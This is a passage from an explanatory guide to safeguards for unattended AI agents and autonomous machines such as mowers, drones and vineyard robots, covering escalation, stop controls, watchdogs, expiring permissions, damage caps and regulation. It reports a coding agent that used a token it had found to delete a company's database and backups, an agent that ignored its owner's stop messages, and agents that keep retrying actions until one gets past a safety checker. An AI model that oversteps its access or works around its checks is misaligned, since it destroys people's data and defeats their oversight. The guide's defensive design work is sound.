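The owner should also name a second contact. In the household this can be the other parent. The smallholder needs a neighbour who can reach the farm, has agreed to be called, and knows what the machine does. The second contact doesn't need the owner's full authority. A neighbour might be allowed to stop the machine or refuse a request, but not to approve a payment.

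The system should contact people in an order fixed in advance. For an urgent problem, it might message the owner, call after five minutes without a reply, and call the second contact after ten. The owner has to let these calls ring even when the phone is silenced at night, which most people will accept only if the system almost never makes them. The contact list should be in settings the agent can't edit. The owner should approve requests in the app, never by replying to a message, because a scammer could imitate the agent's requests.

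### What to do when nobody answers

When the owner doesn't answer, the right response depends on the type of action. The owner is usually asleep, driving or busy, so the system can't treat silence as agreement. It can't always treat silence as refusal either, because some problems get worse while the system waits.

| Type of action | Example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Archive a newsletter | Go ahead, and list it in the morning report |
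| Irreversible, with no deadline | Permanently delete old photographs | Wait |
| Irreversible, with a deadline | Buy concert tickets before midnight | Let the request lapse |
| Urgent, with a prior instruction | The greenhouse reaches 38°C | Follow the instruction, such as opening the vents |
| Urgent, with no instruction | A pump reports an unknown fault | Call the second contact, then go to the safe state |

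Under these rules, asking never gives the agent new permissions. If the owner doesn't answer, the agent may still take a reversible action, because it already had permission and asked only out of doubt. If silence could authorise actions the agent wasn't otherwise allowed to take, a badly designed agent could get around any limit by asking while the owner was asleep.

An action counts as reversible only if the owner will find out in time to undo it. Moving photographs to a bin that empties after 30 days is reversible for a family that reads its weekly summary, but not for one that is away for six weeks. The action must also leave other people unaffected. An agent can withdraw a calendar invitation, but a grandmother may already have booked her train. Many reversible actions can add up to a serious loss, so the cap of 300 archived messages a night still applies when the owner doesn't answer.

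Requests and approvals both need an expiry time. Suppose the agent drafts a message at 11 p.m. saying the family will come to lunch tomorrow, and a parent approves it two days later while clearing a list. The agent should check that the message still makes sense before sending it, or ask again. If a request to buy concert tickets lapses, the family may miss out on them, but that loss is small and predictable. If the agent buys them without a current approval, it could choose the wrong date and be unable to return them.

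A prior instruction lets the owner decide calmly, before the matter is urgent. It should name the trigger, the action and a limit. "If the electricity bill is due tomorrow and I haven't answered, pay up to €150 to the account we used last month" is specific enough for an ordinary program to check. "Deal with urgent bills" leaves the agent to decide what is urgent, so an email with a false deadline could trigger a payment. The maker should offer a short list of likely emergencies during setup, because few owners will think of them unprompted.

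Some products already have a setting for when the owner doesn't answer. Anthropic's documentation describes a mode in which Claude Code refuses any action it would otherwise ask about, so it never waits. This suits a narrow overnight task with a short list of permitted actions, but not the greenhouse, where refusing to open the vents would kill the plants.

A system also has to distinguish an unanswered request from a rejected one. When OpenAI's automated reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The same distinction helps when the agent asks its owner. It should drop an idea the owner refuses, but if the owner doesn't answer, it may put the question on the next evening's list. It should not resend the question every ten minutes.

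The morning report then lets the owner correct what the agent did without an answer. The user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) ended with a screen that would work well for this. It listed only the actions that had run, and participants marked each one as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. A household's report should group the 140 newsletters into one line and list each doubtful action separately.

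### When repeated blocks should end the run

An agent that the checker repeatedly blocks may have misunderstood its task or be following someone else's instructions. Claude Code therefore has a limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Under Anthropic's original rule, reaching that limit ended the run if the agent had no way to ask a person. Anthropic's later documentation describes a more permissive rule, under which the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working.

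Ending the run is the better rule for a household agent that can send or delete, even though continuing could keep one misjudged step from wasting a whole night's work. The checker misses some dangerous actions, so an agent that keeps attempting them will probably succeed eventually. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the checker, ten attempts would have an 84% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but at worst, stopping early leaves the family with an untidy inbox.

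The total of 20 works less well for an agent that runs for weeks. At 2.4 blocks a day, a continuous session would reach it after about eight days even if nothing unusual had happened. OpenAI's Codex instead interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 50 reviews of harmless actions would produce an average of 0.2 false alarms, so ten denials would almost certainly mean that something was wrong. A maker of a long-running household agent should use a similar moving window, end the run when the agent reaches the limit, and leave the owner a short note about what the agent was trying to do.

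## Stopping, undoing and falling back to a safe state

Ending a run after repeated blocks protects the family only if the agent actually stops, and the same is true of pressing a mower's stop button. A stop has to work even when other parts of the system are failing, and it has to leave the system in a state that does little harm until someone arrives.

### What a stop control has to do

A reliable stop cuts power to the dangerous part in a way that software cannot override. In a mower, the current for the blade motor can pass through two switches in series, one that the software controls and one that opens when a person presses the stop button. The motor runs only if both are closed, so the software can stop the blades but cannot start them while the button is down.

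Once stopped, the mower must stay stopped until someone standing next to it resets it. Otherwise, a parent who stops it to pull out a trapped toy could lose a finger when the schedule restarts the blades. The stop also has to work without the internet, because wifi is often weak at the far end of a garden. If Makris is right that a remote command could release the emergency stop on Yarbo's robot, that robot failed the requirement to stay stopped until someone next to it resets it.

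The international standard for robot mowers is IEC 60335-2-107, and CENELEC publishes its European counterpart, EN 50636-2-107. The European standard requires a prominent manual stop on top of the machine that works with a single press of at most 30 newtons, about the weight of three kilograms. The stop must override all other controls and halt every moving part. A single accidental tap cannot restart the mower, because a person has to perform two separate actions, enter a code of at least four characters, or respond to a series of prompts.

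This clause is weaker than the design above in two ways. It does not require the person restarting the mower to be next to it. It also lets the stop depend on electronics and software if it still works during electromagnetic interference and with any one of a list of faults. Those tests do not cover an intruder who sends commands. A pending amendment, CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/FprA4:2026* (2026), mainly concerns obstacle sensors, so it is unlikely to fix either weakness.

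The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. The machine must not start unexpectedly when power or a network connection returns.

The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. This matters more when a machine runs unattended, because nobody may be near the button. CENELEC and IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020) therefore also require a mower to react by itself:

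| Event | Required response |
|---|---|
| Someone lifts or tilts the mower | The blades stop within two seconds |
| The mower stays pressed against an obstacle | The blade stop begins after three seconds, and the wheels stop if contact lasts more than ten |
| The mower is upside down | Neither the wheels nor the blades can start |

A mower that stopped because it lost its boundary signal may resume by itself once the signal returns, after a start-up warning. This is reasonable because nobody chose to stop it. The lifting rule is more controversial. The British standards body's committee voted against an earlier version of the European standard because it thought the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates was too large (BSI, 2018).

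For cleaning and repairs, mowers have a separate disabling device. It can be a removable key, a code, or a battery pack of up to five kilograms that comes out without tools. Once the device is removed or operated, the mower cannot run, although it may still send data or show error messages. IEC includes a warning sign to remove or operate the device before lifting the mower. A household can also keep the key in a kitchen drawer while children play outside.

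### When stopping is the wrong safe state

To choose a safe state, a maker needs to know which parts still work after the fault, who or what is nearby, and how long the system may have to wait for help. A state that is safe for a minute may be dangerous after an hour, so a single safe state rarely suits every fault.

A drone that loses its radio link in flight would fall if it switched off its motors, but it can hover, land or return to its starting point. Hovering gives the link time to recover but uses up the battery. Landing is sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a road or lake. Returning is often the best choice, but the drone may hit a tree if the owner has set the return height too low.

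Wind can also determine whether a drone can return safely. Suppose a drone that flies at 10 metres per second is 900 metres away, with eight minutes of battery left. In calm air it needs 90 seconds to return. Against a wind of 8 metres per second it advances at only 2 metres per second, so it needs seven and a half minutes. If it hovers for one minute first, it can no longer get back. The drone therefore has to keep recalculating whether it can return and, if it can't, land at a suitable place while it still has enough battery to reach one.

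A tractor that stops in a field is usually safe, but one that stops across a road may cause a crash. A six-metre tractor crossing a four-metre track at 1 metre per second blocks the track for ten seconds. Before entering, it should check its position signal, its sensors and the space on the far side. If a minor fault occurs halfway, it should finish crossing slowly, as long as it can still steer and detect people. Otherwise, it has to stop where it is, turn on its warning lights and call for help. The smallholder may be forty minutes away, so her machine should not cross a public road unattended.

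Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks. The regulation also allows a remote supervisor to move an autonomous machine to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device.

In a greenhouse, a controller that shuts down on a hot day can leave the vents closed and the water off, which may kill the crop by evening. Leaving the vents open is no better on a frosty night, so the safe state is a simpler form of control. A vent opener driven by wax that expands as it warms needs no electricity or software. A water valve that closes when the power fails prevents a flood, and a separate battery timer can open it briefly each morning.

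A software agent can also do harm by stopping halfway. If it cancels a family's home insurance and then stops before buying the new policy, the family has no cover. It should buy the new policy first, so that an interruption leaves them with two policies for a while. Similarly, when moving a file, the agent should copy it and check the copy before deleting the original.

### Watchdogs and the cost of needless stops

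A watchdog is a timer that the main program resets several times a second. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and a separate circuit cuts the power to stop the machine. The program should reset the timer only after it has read the sensors and updated the machine's position. Otherwise, one part of the software could keep resetting the timer after the part that steers has frozen.

The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time, but it does not set that time. A longer limit causes fewer needless stops but lets the machine travel further without control.

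Suppose the vineyard machine moves at 3 metres per second and is sent ten radio signals a second, each with a 1% chance of getting lost. That is 288,000 signals in an eight-hour day. If the machine stops after k missing signals in a row, it travels about 0.3 × k metres before reacting and makes about 288,000 × 0.01^k needless stops a day.

| Missing signals before it stops | Distance travelled first | Needless stops |
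|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 2,880 a day |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 29 a day |
| 3 | 0.9 m | One every 3.5 days |
| 4 | 1.2 m | One every 350 days |

Waiting for four missed signals instead of two before stopping adds 0.6 metres to the margin the machine needs at its boundary. This is a good trade if signals are lost independently, but they are often lost in bursts. If a barn blocks the radio for five seconds on every pass, the machine will stop on every pass. Waiting out the gap would mean travelling 15 metres without contact.

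The maker can avoid much of this problem by using separate watchdogs. The one that monitors steering and obstacle sensors should be inside the machine and react within a fraction of a second. The one that monitors the link to the owner's phone can wait much longer if the machine doesn't depend on the phone to avoid people. The machine can resume by itself after losing the radio signal, once the link returns and the area is clear, but if its steering program froze, it should wait for someone to inspect it.

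### Permission that runs out

The same principle can limit an agent over days or weeks. Its permission to work expires unless the owner renews it, so a forgotten task eventually ends.

Recurring tasks in Claude Code belong to a session and can expire, according to Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks*. An unofficial copy of the documentation, jc-aiwiki's *Scheduled tasks*, gives the limit as seven days, after which the task runs one final time and deletes itself. An earlier version of the documentation, quoted in Classmethod's *Regular task automation*, set the limit at three days because it "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run".

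With a seven-day limit, a forgotten hourly task can run about 168 times, compared with 8,760 times in a year with no limit. But the owner of a still-useful task has to renew it 52 times a year, or about 122 times under the three-day limit. Renewing that often can cause approval fatigue, so the renewal screen should list what the task has done since the last renewal.

Expiry also causes needless stops. If permission to sort email expires halfway through a family's two-week holiday, they may come home to a week of unsorted email, which does little harm. When the permission to adjust greenhouse watering expires, watering should return to its fixed morning amount instead of stopping. Tasks that owners schedule in Anthropic's cloud run independently of any session, so owners should give each task an end date, or at least put one in the family calendar.

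### Stopping an agent from outside

Summer Yue's messages failed to stop her agent because they worked only if the agent read and obeyed them. A dependable stop removes something the agent needs in order to act.

| Stop | What the owner does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | Quits the program or switches off the computer | Tasks already running on other servers |
| Revoke access | Cancels the agent's tokens in the email account's settings | Work on local files, and any token the service accepts until it expires |
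| Pause at the provider | Suspends a hosted agent, or disables the key that connects a home agent to its model | A script the agent has already started |

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells owners to stop the agent's central process, close outside access and block risky message channels. If the Mac app supervises that process, the owner should stop the app, since it can restart the process. OpenClaw's *Incident response* adds that owners should replace the agent's passwords and tokens if these may have leaked. Some of the changes take effect only after a restart.

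This is good advice for someone at a keyboard, but a parent on a bus cannot easily follow it. The maker should put a pause button in the phone app that acts on the gateway between the agent and the mailbox. Once somebody presses it, the gateway refuses every request until a parent lifts the pause from their own account. The agent does not need a function for lifting the pause, so it should not have one. The second contact should also have the button.

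An owner at home can switch off the computer running the agent and then revoke the agent's access. Unplugging the router also cuts that agent off from email, although a script may keep deleting local files. Unplugging the router has no effect on an agent that runs on a company's servers.

### How much damage is possible before the stop

Even a perfect stop works only after somebody uses it. The greatest damage before then is:

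actions per minute × minutes until the owner stops the agent × loss per action

If the family takes ten minutes to react, an agent that deletes 60 emails a minute can delete 600 before they stop it. A cap of five deletions a minute limits this to 50. If each lost email costs the family €1 on average, the cap reduces the greatest loss from €600 to €50.

The reaction time starts with the first wrong action, so it includes the time before anyone notices. The rate cap helps when someone reacts quickly, but over an eight-hour night with everyone asleep, the capped agent could still delete 2,400 emails. A household therefore also needs a cap on the total, such as the gateway's limit of 300 archived messages a night.

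Neither cap helps if a single action can destroy everything. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with one command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The same command deleted the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that they were on the same storage volume as the live data.

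No owner could have reacted in nine seconds, so caps should count the emails or files that a command affects, not the number of commands. An agent should have no access to a command that deletes a whole mailbox or photo archive.

### Making actions reversible

Undo reduces the loss per action, the remaining factor in the formula. If the owner can restore all 600 emails, the loss is mostly the time spent restoring them.

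The simplest form of undo is a bin that keeps deleted items for a while. Railway already had one, but it covered only deletions made through the company's website. The agent used a programming interface that deleted data immediately, with a long-lived token it had found on a developer's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway later announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions by either route would stay reversible for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway recovered the data, but an owner should not count on a provider being able to do that.

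A home bin should keep deleted items for at least 30 days, and longer if the owner is away for longer. Forty-eight hours may be enough for a company that notices an outage at once, but a family that leaves at 6 p.m. on Friday and checks its files at 8 a.m. on Monday has been away for 62 hours. The agent must not be able to empty the bin or shorten the retention period.

Railway also has a file-deletion command that blocks AI agents and requires a human to run it. This is a useful extra safeguard, but it works only if the software detects that an agent is using it, so a token without permission to delete is more dependable.

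Messages need a delay before they are sent. Many email services let people undo sending for up to 30 seconds, which doesn't help someone who is asleep. The gateway could hold the agent's overnight messages until 8 a.m. and show them to a parent at 7. This would also delay urgent messages, so the family might exempt a fixed alert to the second contact.

Backups cover mistakes that the bin can't undo, such as the agent overwriting a file with nonsense. A synchronised folder is a poor substitute because it may copy the mistake to every device. The backup should keep several older versions, and the agent should have no password that would let it change them. A separate device can fetch the copies, so the agent's computer never needs access to the backup. A cheaper option is an external drive that a parent connects once a week and then unplugs. The family could then lose up to a week of new files,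 but not the whole archive.

Some effects cannot be undone, such as an injury, a sprayed chemical or a post that other people have copied. Changing a leaked password does not take back what a stranger has already read. The system has to rely on limits and prior approval for actions that could have such effects.

### A stop drill for owners

An owner can practise all this in about half an hour. For the mower:

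1. Keep children and pets indoors, start the mower, approach from behind and press the stop. Check that the wheels and blades stop, without reaching underneath.
2. Try to restart it from the app. If it starts while nobody is next to it, report this to the maker and do not leave the mower running unattended.
3. Turn off the home wifi and test the stop again.
4. Ask everyone who may be at home alone with the mower to stop it without help.
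5. Remove the key or battery and check that the mower will not start.

For the agent:

1. Give it a slow, harmless task, such as labelling 200 copied messages in a test mailbox.
2. Leave the room and stop it with a phone, without sending it a message. Measure the time from deciding to stop it until its last action.
3. Wait ten minutes and check that nothing has restarted.
4. Restore one message from the bin and one file from the backup.
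5. Add the time it would normally take to notice a problem, then multiply the total by the agent's rate cap.

If noticing a problem would take six minutes and stopping the agent takes four, a cap of five actions a minute allows 50 mistakes. If that is too many, the family should lower the cap, which is easier to change than their reaction time. They should repeat the drill each spring and after any major update. The smallholder should do it with her neighbour, who will probably reach the vineyard machine before she does.

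## Driverless machines on small farms

A smallholder's vineyard machine needs the same safeguards as a household's robotic mower, but its failures can do far more harm because it is heavier, may carry chemicals, and runs where other people work or walk. The laws and standards for such machines also tend to rely on a trained person being available, but the smallholder works alone.

### What small farms run

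Lightweight robots that weed, mow or treat vines are the closest farm equivalent of a robot mower. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six Thorvald robots, made by Saga Robotics, that work after dark in 200 acres (about 80 hectares) of organic vineyard in California. Each weighs about 900 pounds (410 kilograms), roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and sprayer. Their ultraviolet lamps damage the DNA of mildew, so they need no chemicals. However, the vineyard is too large to be a smallholding, and a person in the field still controls the robots.

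A farmer can also fit a driverless kit to a compact tractor, as Agtonomy has done with a Kubota. This saves buying a new machine, but the tractor keeps its full weight and power. Larger farms are adopting driverless tractors quickly. According to the University of Illinois' *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop* (2026), driverless fleets farmed more than a million acres in North America in spring 2026, three times as much as a year earlier.

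A virtual fence keeps livestock inside a boundary the farmer draws in an app. Each cow or goat wears a collar that plays a warning sound near the boundary, then gives a mild electric shock if the animal keeps going. A frightened animal can run straight through, so a farmer still needs a real fence beside a road.

Spray drones suit plots that are too small, wet or steep for a tractor. Few smallholders in poorer countries can afford one, but some can hire one with a pilot. India's Namo Drone Didi scheme, approved in 2023, aimed to supply drones to 15,000 women's self-help groups, which would rent drone services to farmers. Hiring gives a farmer with no staff a trained operator for an hour or two, so the drone isn't unattended.

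### How a farm differs from a garden

A moving machine's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Its brakes, or whatever it hits, have to absorb that energy. The speeds below are illustrative.

| Machine | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mower | 10 kg | 0.5 m/s | About 1 joule |
| Light vineyard robot | 410 kg | 0.9 m/s | About 170 joules |
| Tractor and sprayer | 4,100 kg | 3 m/s | About 18,000 joules |

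The tractor and sprayer have about 110 times as much kinetic energy as the light robot, and speed accounts for slightly more of the difference than weight. A machine with little kinetic energy can still be dangerous. Yarbo's 90-kilogram robot pinned a man to the ground at low speed, and a blade can injure someone even when the machine is standing still.

Downhill slopes lengthen the braking distance. If a machine can brake at 2 m/s² on level ground, gravity cancels about 1.5 m/s² of that on a 15% downhill slope, so the braking distance from 1 m/s grows from 0.25 to about 0.9 metres. On a 20% slope, almost no braking is left, and the machine may slide to the bottom of the row.

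A farmer may not be able to warn everyone who could come near a driverless machine, whereas a family can tell everyone who uses the garden when the mower will run. The farm may have seasonal pickers, a contractor who arrives unannounced, and a public footpath that the farmer has no right to close. Hills and tall vines can also block phone and satellite signals, so a machine may stop where nobody can see or contact it.

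### California's operator rule

Californians have argued for years about whether farm machines may work without a driver. A workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires all self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Agri-Pulse reports that the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines.

*Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022) reproduces the rule, including an exception for machines that follow a furrow. The operator need not ride on such a machine if it travels at two miles an hour (0.9 metres per second) or less, the operator can clearly see its path and any nearby workers, and its controls are within ten feet and easy to reach.

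Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces the rule, and a separate seven-member standards board can change it. In 2019 the board rejected a petition from equipment manufacturers to allow driverless machines, after Cal/OSHA found too little research on their safety.

In August 2021 Cal/OSHA let two employers in Northern California test driverless electric tractors made by Monarch under a temporary variance, which is permission to depart from a rule. Each tractor gave a warning when a worker came within 33 feet (10 metres), slowed within 16 feet (5 metres) and stopped within 7 feet (2 metres).

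That December, Monarch's chief executive, Praveen Penmetsa, petitioned the board for a general exception. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board listed the proposed conditions in its decision:

- Someone rides on the tractor for the first 500 hours or the first year.
- The tractor then works for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board. It alerts a remote operator on the site whenever it detects an obstacle.
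- A single accident or close call in either stage prevents it from moving on to the next.
- It always stops before anyone comes within 7 feet, whatever implement it carries.
- It has stop buttons on both sides and at the rear, a system that keeps it inside its working area, and warning signs at every entrance.

These conditions are stricter than any a household mower has to meet, but they have weaknesses. An owner who would lose progress by reporting a close call has a reason not to, and a thousand hours without an accident proves little about the risk of rare accidents. The listed conditions also set no speed limit. At 3 metres per second, the tractor in the earlier margin example needs 3.75 metres to stop. If it starts slowing when a worker is 16 feet away, it stops about 1.1 metres from them, well inside the 7-foot limit, even if the worker stands still.

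Cal/OSHA recommended rejecting the petition because it had too little data to conclude that the tractor was as safe as a human operator. Kernazitskas, an engineer on the board's staff, was more open to change and recommended an advisory committee, noting that a modern tractor's controls might be on a phone or laptop. On 16 June 2022 the board rejected the petition by four votes to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). The board considered the rule clear and wanted to see the results of the variance first.

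### When a field counts as empty

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA eased the restriction without changing the rule. Agri-Pulse describes a memo that allows driverless farm vehicles if no workers are in the zone of danger. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that a field with no employees in it is not a "place of employment", so Cal/OSHA has no jurisdiction there. The newspaper reported in August 2026 that the agency had not confirmed this reading, but the position in the memo appears to be much the same.

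According to Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*, the memo cleared the way for GUSS's driverless sprayers, which already worked without people around because of the chemicals. One person in a pickup truck beside the field monitors up to eight of them on a laptop.

If the law is read as protecting only employees, a field can be legally empty while a walker on a footpath or a neighbour's child is in it. This reading suits a lone farmer, who often has no workers in the field, but she needs to apply a stricter test and ask whether anybody could be there.

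The board agreed in November 2024 to set up an advisory committee. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* calls this a dramatic change and notes that it followed the appointment of a new chair, Joseph Alioto. Growers, manufacturers, unions and academics met three times in 2025, and the staff then proposed four options:

| Option | What would change |
|---|---|
| Light machines first | Only light, low-powered, slow machines could work near people |
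| Supervised testing | A safety driver or nearby observer would be present during tests |
| Approval before use | Cal/OSHA would review each machine, and companies would report accidents and near misses |
| No new rule | Companies would keep applying for individual variances |

On 20 November 2025 the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and asked for a faster solution, according to *California Advocacy* (2025), published by the equipment manufacturers' association AEM. AEM had warned that a process modelled on the one for driverless cars could take almost a decade. Monarch, whose trial was supposed to supply the evidence, had notified the state on 19 November that it was laying off 97 workers, so it could no longer be relied on to provide that evidence.

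None of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's agendas from January to August 2026 mentioned the subject. The board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a new online stakeholder meeting for 1 December 2026. The 1970s rule remains in force, so driverless machines still can't work among employees without a variance.

### Growers, unions and the missing data

Growers argue that the rule keeps people in danger. Monarch's petition attributed about a third of farm deaths to tractor accidents. Driverless tractors remove the risk of a driver being crushed in a rollover, and they keep people away from pesticides during spraying. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called it absurd that the ban covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already work.

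Unions and safety officials want evidence first. The committee's staff found almost no injury data on driverless tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones, so a lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors AC Shutske presentation*, the agricultural safety researcher John Shutske recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including the reliability of each safety component and records of what the machine encounters over several seasons.

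Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers says the two sides reached an impasse because unions wanted data from California workplaces, which the law prevents anyone from collecting. He is only partly right. Work in empty fields shows how often a machine leaves its boundary or breaks down, though not how well it avoids people. Variances can provide that missing data, and Monarch's tractors detected workers thousands of times a month while operating under one. But applying for a variance is slow, and by late 2025 only Monarch had completed the process.

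Starting with light, slow machines is probably the best of the four options for smallholders. Anyone can check a machine's weight and speed, but judging how well it detects people takes expert testing. These machines would also produce data while their mistakes were less likely to kill. But the limits need to be set carefully. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* notes that some high-performance mowers already exceed the proposed limits. A weight limit also doesn't make blades safer, so a light mowing robot would need a separate rule for its cutting parts.

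### The supervisor in EU law

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will allow mobile machines to work without an operator's constant involvement if they ensure their own essential safety functions. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with a protected perimeter or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. It must do both if the maker's risk assessment calls for it. The detection requirement probably doesn't cover hedgehogs, because they aren't domestic animals and pose little danger to the machine.

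Annex III, section 3.2.4, adds a "supervisory function" where relevant. It works as follows:

1. The machine sends a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position.
2. It alerts the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention, including ones that are about to happen.
3. The supervisor can stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, but nothing else.
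4. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine can't operate.

A lone farmer meets the regulation's definition of this supervisor, which is simply the person responsible for supervision, with no required training. The regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so she doesn't have to watch a screen all night. The same annex directs makers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is close to Bainbridge's argument.

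These design requirements can ensure that the machine calls the owner, but not that she wakes up. A maker should therefore assume that nobody will answer and have the machine enter its safe state as soon as it sends a serious alert. The regulation supports this design because it requires the machine to perform its safety functions itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders.

Read literally, the condition that the supervisor must be able to see the machine would let a broken camera disable the remote stop just when she needs it. A maker can avoid this by making the machine stop automatically whenever the picture fails.

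The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors, wheeled or tracked, that fall under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 167/2013* (2013), but it applies to machinery mounted on them. The tractor law defines a tractor partly by a design speed of at least 6 km/h, so a vineyard robot limited to 0.9 metres per second (3.2 km/h) falls under the Machinery Regulation. A tractor ten times as heavy may need no supervisory function, although it has its own safety rules. A driverless kit is harder to classify because it could count as part of the tractor or as machinery mounted on it. A buyer should ask the seller which law the maker followed.

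A machine that reached the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027 remains legal to sell, so a robot bought next spring may lack these features. A hobbyist who builds a farm robot and puts it to use counts as its manufacturer under the regulation's definition, even if the robot never leaves the farm.

The regulation requires sprayers to be designed so that they put the chemical on the target, prevent drift and don't leak when spraying stops. This helps, but the farmer still has to follow the wind limits.

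### ISO 18497 and the Australian code

ISO 18497 is the main international standard for automated farm machines. According to Kernazitskas's summary, the 2018 version requires a machine to locate people and obstacles, stay inside its working area, and check that its hazard zone is clear before each movement. If an obstacle enters that zone, the machine must give an alarm and go to its safe state. A local or remote operator must be able to start, stop and adequately supervise the machine.

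ISO 18497 sets out principles without specific benchmarks, so a smallholder can't tell from a brochure that mentions it how far away the robot can detect a crouching child, or how often it fails to. A newer edition divides the standard into parts. BSI's *Agricultural machinery and tractors. Safety of partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery* describes the part on design principles, which covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use but leaves detailed requirements to other parts. The smallholder should ask the maker for the test results behind any claim of conformity.

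Australia has relied more on guidance. In 2021, grain growers, machinery dealers and precision-farming specialists published a voluntary code of practice for farm machines with autonomous functions. The code gives practical advice on managing the machines' risks, but workplace safety law still applies in full. A large farm can divide the work of assessing the site, controlling access, maintaining the machine and planning for emergencies among several people, but a lone farmer has to do it all with no one else to check for mistakes.

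### Sharing or hiring a supervisor

Smallholders can buy some of the supervision they lack. A cooperative could employ one person to supervise its members' machines, or a dealer could offer the service with the robot. Suppose a night supervisor costs €25 an hour, or €200 for an eight-hour night, which is too much for one small vineyard. If eight farms share the supervisor, just as one person monitors eight GUSS sprayers, each farm pays €25 a night. Over ten nights a year, each pays €250 instead of €2,000.

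A shared supervisor has time for only so many farms. If each machine sends two alerts a night and each alert takes 15 minutes to resolve, eight machines take up four hours of an eight-hour night. The supervisor would then be busy about half the time when an alert arrives, so every machine has to be able to wait safely.

A remote supervisor also can't pull a branch out of a wheel. If one alert in ten needs someone on site, eight farms will need one or two visits a night. The GUSS operator is parked beside the field and can fix such problems, but a supervisor 50 kilometres away needs a local helper. For most cooperatives it would be cheaper to leave the machine parked until morning and pay for visits only when it is blocking something or has injured someone.

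Remote supervision depends on a signal. Under the EU rule, a machine must stop if its supervisory function stops working, so a few rows without coverage can end the night's work. Before buying a machine, the farmer should walk the rows with a phone on the same network and note where the connection fails. A radio relay on the barn may fix the gaps. Otherwise, she can leave those rows off the machine's map and mow them herself.

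A dealer probably knows the machine better than a cooperative's employee does, and may notice the same fault on several farms. But a farmer who relies on a single company can lose both the service and the use of her machine if that company fails, as Monarch's customers might have feared in November 2025. Her contract should therefore let her transfer supervision to someone else. The dealer's access also creates the risk that Yarbo's owners faced, so each machine needs its own credentials, and the supervisor's account should only be able to stop the machine, start it and move it to safety.

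### Mowing a two-hectare vineyard at night

Suppose the smallholder wants a 400-kilogram robot to mow two of her four hectares. The block measures 200 by 100 metres, with rows 100 metres long and 2.5 metres apart, and a public footpath runs along one side. The robot has about 80 strips to mow, or 8,000 metres. At 0.9 metres per second that takes about two and a half hours, or three with the turns.

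At night there are no workers and few walkers, but hedgehogs are active. If the maker can't show that the robot reliably avoids small animals, she should run it in the first three hours of daylight, before anyone starts work. The rest of the plan stays the same.

| Part of the plan | Setting |
|---|---|
| Boundary | At least 1.5 metres inside the block's edge and 3 metres from the footpath, with no crossing of paths or tracks |
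| Entry check | She looks down every row from the end, closes the gates and confirms in the app that the block is empty |
| Don't start if | The ground is wet, the position is uncertain by more than 10 centimetres, a sensor fails its self-test, or she hasn't confirmed |
| Stop if | A person or animal comes near, the connection fails, or the robot tilts or slips |
| Alert contact | The smallholder, at home with her phone set to ring, then her neighbour |
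| Safe state | Blades off, brakes on without needing power, lights on, and no restart after a fault until someone has inspected it |

The boundary follows from the margin formula. With half a metre of overhang, a position error of 5 centimetres, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs a margin of about 1.2 metres on level ground and 1.4 metres on a 10% slope. The extra distance beside the footpath allows for a walker who steps aside or a dog on a long lead.

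The entry check has to be short enough that she will actually do it. Walking every row would mean covering 8 kilometres in the dark. Walking 200 metres along the ends of the rows with a strong torch takes about ten minutes, although she could still miss someone lying in long grass. The check also can't catch anyone who enters afterwards, so the robot needs to detect them.

She should confirm the check shortly before the start, and the confirmation should expire after perhaps 30 minutes. If she falls asleep before confirming, the robot stays parked. She confirms only about ten times a year, so approval fatigue is less likely than with an agent that asks every day.

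If the robot stops at 1 a.m. because a deer is standing between the vines, it can resume once its sensors confirm that the area is clear. If it stops because it has slipped, it should send an alert and stay where it is, since trying to drive home could take it further down the slope. The owner can check the camera to decide whether to get up. Unless someone is hurt or the robot has left its boundary, she can go back to sleep and collect it in the morning.

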